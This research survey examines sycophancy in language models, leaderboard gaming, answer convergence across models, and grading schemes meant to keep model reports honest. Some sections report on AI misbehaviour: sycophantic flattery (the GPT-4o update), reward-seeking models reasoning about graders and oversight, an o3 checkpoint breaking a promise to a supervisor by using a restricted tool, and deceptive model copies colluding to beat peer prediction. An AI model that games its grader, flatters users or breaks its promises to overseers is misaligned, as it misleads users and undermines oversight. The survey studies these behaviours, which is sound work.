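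Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggested answers to models, attributing them either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. The model had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and on those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the reliable source's suggestion only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. System prompts that warned only about deferring to users made models less responsive to reliable sources too.

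The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which counts against the idea that the models defer to please the reader. The result doesn't rule out that approval during training created the habit.

Training against sycophancy can have the same cost as prompting. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated giving in to pressure from responding to evidence. If a model's first answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model received a note with supporting evidence for the correct answer. They then used direct preference optimization to train four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes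 for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself when the user states the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Numerical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On fact checking, the training reduced the model's updating, which Ma and colleagues wanted to keep, more than its yielding, which they wanted to remove. On obscure facts, the model yielded less and updated more, so the loss of updating is not inevitable. Across the four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating also fell, sometimes only slightly. The four cases in which the training did not reduce yielding all involved Qwen3-8B,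 which rarely yielded to begin with.

Training on both kinds of example at once helped, but it still failed to improve the two behaviors together in seven of the 16 cases. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may be why they are hard to separate.

A model can also avoid conforming by no longer committing to an answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy, given without reasoning, turned about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers into expressions of uncertainty.

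Correct peers may help a model less than wrong peers harm it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), six wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because both baselines come from a mixed group in which three of the six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most support. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

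### Room to reason

A model is more likely to tell good corrections from bad ones if it can check the answer itself. When Hussain and Nielbo let models reason step by step before answering, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On subjects that depend on recall, neither changed much. Even with reasoning, the trade-off between resistance and receptivity remained on GPQA, where the models seldom reached the right answer.

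Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the length of the reply can decide whether an objection does harm or good. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user objected without giving a reason. The model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. If a is the model's first accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

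change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B initially answered about 66 percent of MMLU questions correctly. When its reply to an objection was limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 percent of its right ones. Its break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which these changes cancel out, was therefore 59 percent. The objection lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones. The break-even accuracy rose to 76 percent, and the objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

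With more room to reason, this model abandoned correct answers somewhat more often, but it corrected wrong ones so much more often that the objection improved its accuracy overall. Part of the gain may have come from the reasoning rather than the objection, because Lee took the model's first answer without letting it reason. A model that had already reasoned before its first answer might gain much less from an objection.

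### Stubborn or contrarian

A stubborn model moves too little toward other people's views, while a contrarian model moves away from them. Both fail to accept a correction when they are wrong. They can be told apart when another speaker agrees with a model's correct answer, because a stubborn model keeps the answer and a contrarian model gives it up.

Most of the evidence is of stubbornness. Ma and colleagues, Hussain and Nielbo, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad all found that measures against conformity made models less likely to accept good corrections. Their tests were not designed to detect contrarianism, because no speakers supported answers that the model already had right.

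Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3 8B with opposing claims. For example, a user said either that the Earth is flat or that it is round, and asked if the model agreed. Buchan then applied activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. The pattern was the difference between the model's average internal state before disagreeing and its average state before agreeing.

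Steering nearly eliminated agreement on matters of taste where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. It also cut agreement with well-established facts by 20 percent. With a more neutral question and weaker steering, agreement with such facts fell from 100 to 70 percent. Rejecting facts it had always accepted is contrarian behavior, but Buchan produced it by steering one small model directly toward disagreement. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training against sycophancy has the same effect.

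Weng and colleagues' experiment contains another possible case of contrarianism. In one version, six peers gave wrong answers for five rounds and then switched to the correct one. Of the questions each model had answered correctly alone, GPT-4o got 27 percent wrong after the peers switched, Llama 3.1 405B 43 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B 91 percent.

Some distrust is reasonable after five errors in a row. If the model began with no view of the group's reliability, the standard estimate is that the group will now be right one time in seven. On a question with four options, the group's support for an answer should then halve the odds that it is correct, so a model that was 80 percent sure of that answer should still be 67 percent sure. That could justify dropping answers the model was unsure of, but probably not nine answers out of ten. The models may also have been imitating the errors they had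 just read rather than opposing the group.

Newer models show little sign of contrarianism under ordinary conditions. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, the group's choice of a word made the six models significantly less likely to pick it in only two of 396 questions. But the group always chose a word that the model seldom picked by itself, so the model often could not pick it much less.

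## Observations of released models

Companies rarely publish how they graded a released model, so outsiders usually can't tell which grading rule caused a behavior. The best-documented exception is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

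OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

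Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, which is consistent with the result if the signals are added together. Suppose the main signal scores correcting answers 1 point higher than agreeing ones on average, and two changes each favor agreement by 0.6. Correcting answers still lead by 0.4 with either change alone, but agreeing answers lead by 0.2 with both, and light training then makes agreement more common.

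OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and the results of the general behavior tests looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

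The new signal came from users giving a thumbs-up to a single answer, not from comparing rival answers. But the rater had also written the prompt and usually had no answer key, which is close to the yes-men model. Shapira and colleagues suspected that this arrangement produces more sycophancy. Rival answers were compared directly at the launch decision, because OpenAI's trials with users measure side-by-side preferences as well as ratings. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching sycophancy caused by user approval, because the same kind of judge is answering the same kind of question.

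The episode is good evidence that changing the reward signals changed a released model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the ratings in particular were responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, is a simple example of comparative grading. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

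In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). The version Meta released to the public came 32nd (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the entry "to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized entries and that Meta had labeled this one experimental.

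The leaderboard clearly influenced what Meta submitted. But this case is a poor example of a leaderboard changing what the public gets, because users noticed that the public version lacked the submitted version's expressive style.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This shows that developers can train models to do well on the leaderboard, but not how the models' answers change. The researchers disclose that some of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

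Private testing also rewards luck. If 27 equally good variants each get a noisy score, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. The operators of the leaderboard, which they now call Arena, dispute how much this matters. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would turn an even chance of winning into 51.6 percent, and they say that the gain disappears as new votes come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage that comes from a style voters prefer.

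Arena's operators have tried to separate style from quality by estimating how much length and formatting, and later emojis and emotional tone, contribute to a win. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational. Longer answers may win partly because they contain better explanations, so adjusting for length can remove some real quality. Chen, Chiang and colleagues remark in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on the leaderboard seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Training for votes might produce this change, but so would a company's deliberate effort to make its chatbot friendlier.

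All this evidence concerns scores and style. A cheerful answer full of emojis can still correctly say that Saturn has the most moons. To show that leaderboards change stated beliefs, someone would have to compare the factual claims of a model tuned for votes with those of the same model without the tuning, preferably on questions where voters share a misconception. The two versions of Maverick would have suited this comparison, but the published comparisons cover only their ranks and writing style.

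### Similar answers from different companies

If companies train for similar judges, their models might drift toward the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists' directions matched, with 1 meaning identical directions. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

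These figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated prompts score, but that is a very easy comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to the same prompt by their main idea and found that even answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. About 80 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected used a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that estimates of excess agreement can nearly vanish when the analyst changes the assumption about how often independent models would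 agree.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids much of this dispute by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

Older surveys of American students allow a comparison between models and people in 20 of the categories. In 18 of them, the most common answer had a larger share among models than among students. Its share averaged 69 percent for models and 36 percent for students. Only 31 percent of the students named oak first when listing trees. The comparison is rough, because the students came from a narrow group and were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

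Forecasts are stated beliefs that can turn out to be wrong, and released models tend to make similar errors in them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

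A correlation this high is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it seems, because all the forecasters miss the same surprises. In the running example, two honest forecasters with independent noise make errors that correlate at 0.5. If their signals are a third as precise as the prior, the correlation is 0.75. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often.

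### Why the answers are similar

Comparative grading is one possible explanation for the similarity between different companies' models. Their raters may share tastes, including the preference for typical text, and developers may use the same public reward models. The main alternative is that the models learned from much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data alongside similar training objectives and overlapping alignment methods. Models may also learn from one another's output.

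Open models allow a partial test, because some developers publish a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often three of them gave the most common answer in Parikh's census:

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After imitating example answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

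Most of the change came before any training on comparisons. Part of the first step is learning to reply with one word, so Parikh also looked at the base models' probabilities. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first among the six or so leading answers in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the same idea by changing a model's training. They taught a base model to follow instructions with about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on topics outside the test. The model still repeated certain images for most topics. When they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt that image and compared time to a river 48 percent of the time. It adopted an unusual image only after the training data included five to seven copies of the example. They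 conclude that imitation training can reveal and strengthen shared answers but does not create them.

The repeated copies show that this conclusion is a little too strong. In Parikh's test, the OLMo 3.1 base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but it did so 14 percent of the time after imitation training. Preference training then cut this to 7 percent, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2 percent. Later training can also undo similarity on a larger scale. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base differed greatly in the census, with one giving fairly common answers and the other some of the most unusual.

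*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier research most often attributes the loss of variety to training done after the base model. This explanation is compatible with the newer results if the preferences come from the base model and later training concentrates the answers on them. It does not identify comparative grading as the cause, because later training also includes imitation.

Shared raters and reward models therefore look like a minor cause in these open models. Whether the same is true of commercial models is unknown, because the companies do not publish their preference data. Grading could also have an indirect effect through the model-written answers that OpenAI says it uses in imitation training.

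Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models add to the problem by scoring one answer above others that people like equally well. They found that the models' scores match human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. However, correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range of data, so this result alone does not show that reward models favor the same answer.

### Models that reason about their grader

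Some recent models reason about how their developers grade them. In a March 2026 post on what it calls "metagaming", OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 wrote more and more about rewards, hidden tests and oversight during a phase of capability training that came before any safety training. In one test, a version saved partway through training decided what to tell a safety board partly by considering which answer would earn the most reward.

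Written reasoning is an unreliable measure because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs and observed how the models behaved in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

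They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some behavior and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it.

The second authority is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognize that as a test. To check the method, they trained models to please one known authority. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified which authority it was.

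In the most striking experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often two o3 checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before training on any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the training did not make it more dishonest. The training showed that the checkpoint could be honest and that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

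Neither checkpoint was publicly available. The clearest measurement on a released model is for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which had an average gap of 33 points in a test of programming style. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points. There is evidence that Anthropic's models represent the grader, but no measurement of a gap. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

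Safety training removes some of this reasoning, or at least some of what the model writes down. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, OpenAI found reasoning about oversight or reward in 55 percent of the late checkpoint's attempts and 3 percent of the released o3's. In an impossible coding task, the rate fell only from 62 to 58 percent. Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

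A model like this is closer to the speaker in the economic models, because it can work out a distortion that would be rewarded, even if it never produced that distortion in training and the judge is unfamiliar. It could answer Jupiter for a grader it expects to share the popular belief and Saturn for one with an answer key, or overstate its forecasts only when it believes it is in a contest. Højmark and colleagues tested programming style and honesty about tasks, so their results don't show whether current models adjust factual claims in this way. Their graders were also automated systems for scoring code, not judges comparing rival answers.

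If models adjust their claims, the usual test for sycophancy becomes less reliable, because a reward-seeking model may tailor even its neutral answer to what it predicts the researchers will reward.

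## Grading rules designed to keep reports honest

Developers can try to design a grading rule under which an AI system scores best by reporting honestly. This is fairly easy when the grader will eventually learn the truth, but much harder when the grader won't, as is usually the case for someone rating chatbot replies.

### Scoring each report by its own error

The most direct way to reward honesty is to announce a proper scoring rule in advance and score each report against the outcome. A developer can still compare a model's samples with one another during training, as long as they only subtract an average and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

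Proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 70 percent and two forecasters who say 90 and 51 percent. The Brier score ranks the second higher because the squared distance between that forecast and the true probability is 0.036, compared with 0.040 for the first. The spherical score, another proper rule, ranks the first higher. For numerical estimates, the rule also determines which answer is best. Suppose a speaker thinks a bridge has a 60 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 40 percent chance of costing $3 million. The speaker should report the mean, $1.8 million, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median, $1 million, if it is the absolute error.

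This design fails when nobody ever learns the outcome. A developer might use a rater's verdict instead, but a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about the event it scores. Suppose a system is 80 percent sure that Saturn has the most moons but expects 70 percent of raters to think Jupiter does and mark Saturn wrong. If the rater's verdict counts as the outcome, the system gets its best expected score by giving Saturn a probability of 30 percent. This is an honest forecast of the rater's verdict, but a system that gives it as an answer to the user's question is conforming to the raters' opinion instead of reporting its own.

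A majority vote among models is not a safe substitute for the outcome either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A model giving the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that more consistent answers were more often correct in all 12 comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

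### Prize lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues remove the reason to overstate in a forecasting contest by using the scores to set the odds of a lottery. With n entrants, each entrant wins with probability

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score can be 1 minus the Brier penalty. Everyone starts with an equal chance and gains or loses according to the comparison. An entrant cannot change the others' scores, so the best it can do is maximize its own expected score, which takes an honest report.

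The table applies this to the earlier contest between two forecasters, where the first thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and the second thinks it has a 90 percent chance. The second reports honestly.

| First forecaster's report | Chance of winning if the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, by the first forecaster's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
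| 91% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

Overstating raises the first forecaster's chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent in the ordinary contest but slightly lowers it in the lottery.

Making each entrant's chance of winning proportional to its score would not keep reports honest. The total of the scores depends on the outcome, so a point adds more to an entrant's chance when everyone scores badly. In the example, the first forecaster would then do best to report about 72 percent.

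The lottery often picks the wrong winner. If the true probability is 80 percent, the first forecaster is the better one but wins only 50.5 percent of the time. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other contest that keeps reports honest picks the better of two forecasters more often when there is only one event.

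With several questions, the organizer can average each entrant's chances across them, and honesty remains the best strategy even if the questions are related. In the earlier example of 100 questions that all depend on an election, the honest forecaster had a 4 percent chance of beating two gamblers. The lottery raises this to 34 percent and gives each gambler 33 percent. The limit of 2/n applies however many questions there are.

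A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win, but this can take many questions. If the two forecasters above each repeated their forecast on every question, and each event really had an 80 percent chance, the better one would need about 27,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of winning. Adding up the Brier scores of honest forecasts would take about 175. The lottery version also requires entrants to believe that the questions are unrelated, which rules out the election example.

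Neither version can use the logarithmic score, because it has no lower limit and the formula could then produce negative chances.

A lottery makes sense only when there is a single prize, such as first place on a leaderboard. A company that used one to choose which model to release would have to accept the worse model whenever it won the draw. In training, developers can reward every sample, so they can use the score difference directly. The lottery builds on a rule that Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed in 2004, which rewards each forecaster with its score minus the average of the others' scores. RLOO, the training method that produced well-calibrated forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, does the same subtraction.

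### Peer prediction

When there is no outcome to score against, a grader can compare speakers with one another without rewarding mere agreement. Peer prediction rewards an answer for making other speakers' answers easier to predict. In the version that matters most here, the score is

score = ln P(peer's answer, given the speaker's answer) − ln P(peer's answer).

The second term measures how well a predictor could guess the peer's answer without the speaker's help. A speaker therefore gets little credit for matching an answer everyone expected.

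The moon question shows the difference. Suppose again that everyone starts out 80 percent sure of Jupiter and that each speaker's private evidence points to the right planet 70 percent of the time. A predictor who hasn't heard any speakers sees a 38 percent chance that a given speaker's evidence points to Saturn. After one speaker reports evidence for Saturn, the chance rises to 45 percent for the next speaker. The table shows what a speaker with evidence for Saturn can expect if the others honestly say which planet their evidence points to.

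| Speaker says | Chance of matching a peer | Average peer-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 45% | +0.009 |
| Jupiter | 55% | −0.016 |

If the grader rewarded plain agreement, the speaker would do better to say Jupiter. Under peer prediction, Saturn is the better answer, because a match on Saturn adds 0.16 to the score and a match on Jupiter adds only 0.06, while a mismatch subtracts 0.12 with either answer.

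The speaker in this example reports its evidence rather than its overall best guess, which would still be Jupiter. A user who wants the most likely answer therefore needs someone to combine the reports with the prior.

The original mechanism dates from 2005 and requires the grader to know in advance how speakers' evidence is related. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces that knowledge with a language model's estimates of how probable one text is given another. Lu, Xu and colleagues tested this on reviews of machine-learning papers. Replacing a human review with one written by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further.

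Reviews by two people who read only the abstract can also help predict each other. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that rewards a review only for what it adds to a summary of the paper. It penalized the machine-written reviews more heavily. Chatbots have a similar problem when they learn the same popular error from the same text. Adjusting for it would require knowing which beliefs the models share for bad reasons.

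### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, often a very small one, used each model's full written answer to predict the other models' answers. This predictor did not need to know which answers were correct.

In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the one with the higher peer-prediction score as the better one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on an AI judge's verdicts recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

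The experiment shows that training with peer prediction can undo earlier training that taught a model to deceive. It provides less support for using the method on ordinary models, because similar training hardly changed Llama without that earlier step. The experiment did not test whether the method reduces sycophancy.

Small predictors often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the problem by itself and so depends more on the clue, which makes a misleading clue more costly. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

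| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The negative correlations mean that the largest predictor tended to favor wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label, but this does not explain the negative values.

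The advantage of small predictors was also inconsistent. When one copy of a model answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the pair of models. The best result came from a predictor larger than the models it was scoring.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. Across categories, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. This suggests the scores may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions like the one about moons, which a speaker has to answer from memory rather than by reasoning.

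In a talk about the study, Qiu and colleagues illustrated the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, though many people say three. Someone who knows the answer can often guess that others will say three, but someone who thinks it is three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. Qiu and colleagues claim in the study that the same is true of models, so a well-informed answer helps to predict a poorly informed one but not the reverse.

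The formula doesn't fully support this argument. With an ideal predictor, each of two answers helps predict the other equally well, so comparing them gives both speakers the same score. A better-informed speaker can score higher only through comparisons with additional speakers or because the predictor is imperfect.

### Collusion in peer prediction

The proofs in Qiu and colleagues' study assume that all the models and the predictor share the same prior, or that there are many of them with priors drawn from the same population. A model then gains nothing, or at most a little, by being dishonest while the others are honest. With a shared prior, no other equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty. The proofs do not cover groups that change their answers together.

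In experiments with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a predictor with 7 billion parameters penalized a single deceptive copy. But when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller predictor, switching from deception to honesty raised a copy's score on the whole, even when most of the group was deceptive.

Part of the danger comes from a predictor that does not adapt. In the moon example, suppose every speaker always says Saturn, but the predictor still assumes honest reports. Each speaker then scores 0.16 every time, while honest speakers average about 0.006. If the predictor adapted, the speakers who always say Saturn would score zero, because it could already predict every answer.

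Copies of one model that train together could drift into such a habit without planning it, much as models trained on their own majority votes came to answer 0 to unrelated questions. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, which left little opportunity for this. Training may also fail to reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that speakers can learn from experience, have no long-run regret about their strategy, and still not end up telling the truth.

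Other researchers have adapted the idea. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn and combine their answers into a final one, which serves as the training target. They then measure how informative each model's answer is about the final one. This may work well when the combined answer is usually right, but any error that all the models share would become part of the target. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang et al. (2026) apply peer prediction to the sources that an AI system summarizes. Their method filters out unreliable sources, and it made the summaries more accurate.

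### A penalty for agreeing with false views

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the usual preference training but subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement.

The size follows from their earlier result. Training at strength β multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. A penalty of λ lowers every agreeing answer's score by λ, which multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ). The odds therefore stay the same if e^(−βλ) M₁ = M₀, or

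λ = (1/β) ln(M₁/M₀).

If M₁ is already smaller than M₀, no penalty is necessary.

In the moon question, a penalty of 0.85 cancels Jupiter's lead of 0.85, so the model keeps saying Jupiter 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on the strength of training. In the earlier example with a few brilliant corrections, it is about 0.37 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 1, because at β = 1 those corrections already make agreement rarer.

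Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model less than any other that keeps agreement from rising. It preserves the relative odds among the agreeing answers and among the correcting answers, so the model can still learn whatever else the raters reward. However, it does not reduce the agreement the model started with.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement steady. Agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose a model agrees 20 percent of the time on each of two prompts, and the agreeing answers lead by 0.85 on the first and by 0 on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of about 0.48 keeps the average at 20 percent, but agreement rises to 27 percent on the first prompt and falls to 13 percent on the second.

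They did not test the penalty in training. They cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that such penalties can work. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers, and then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

To test it, they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. They measured how much more often the feedback became positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, up to 32 answers, this gap grew under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one.

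The result is encouraging, but it concerns selection among finished answers, not training, and opinions about poems can't be checked against correct answers. Papadatos and Freedman left the question of harm to the answers' other qualities for later work. Their probe also gives negative scores to answers it classifies as independent, so subtracting the score gives those answers a bonus. If the probe misclassified opposition as independence, the bonus would reward contrarianism.

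### Detecting agreement with false views

The penalty requires a detector that can tell both whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. A detector that checks only for agreement would penalize a model for confirming something true. Suppose a user correctly suggests Saturn, the model would otherwise agree 80 percent of the time, and the detector wrongly applies the penalty of 0.85. The model would then agree 63 percent of the time at β = 1 and 24 percent at β = 3. This would resemble the loss of updating that Ma and colleagues found after training models to resist pressure.

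Developers need an answer key or a reliable fact-checker to judge whether the user is wrong, and they often have neither. They could train the system on questions with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to other questions, but an average penalty set on the known questions may be wrong for the rest.

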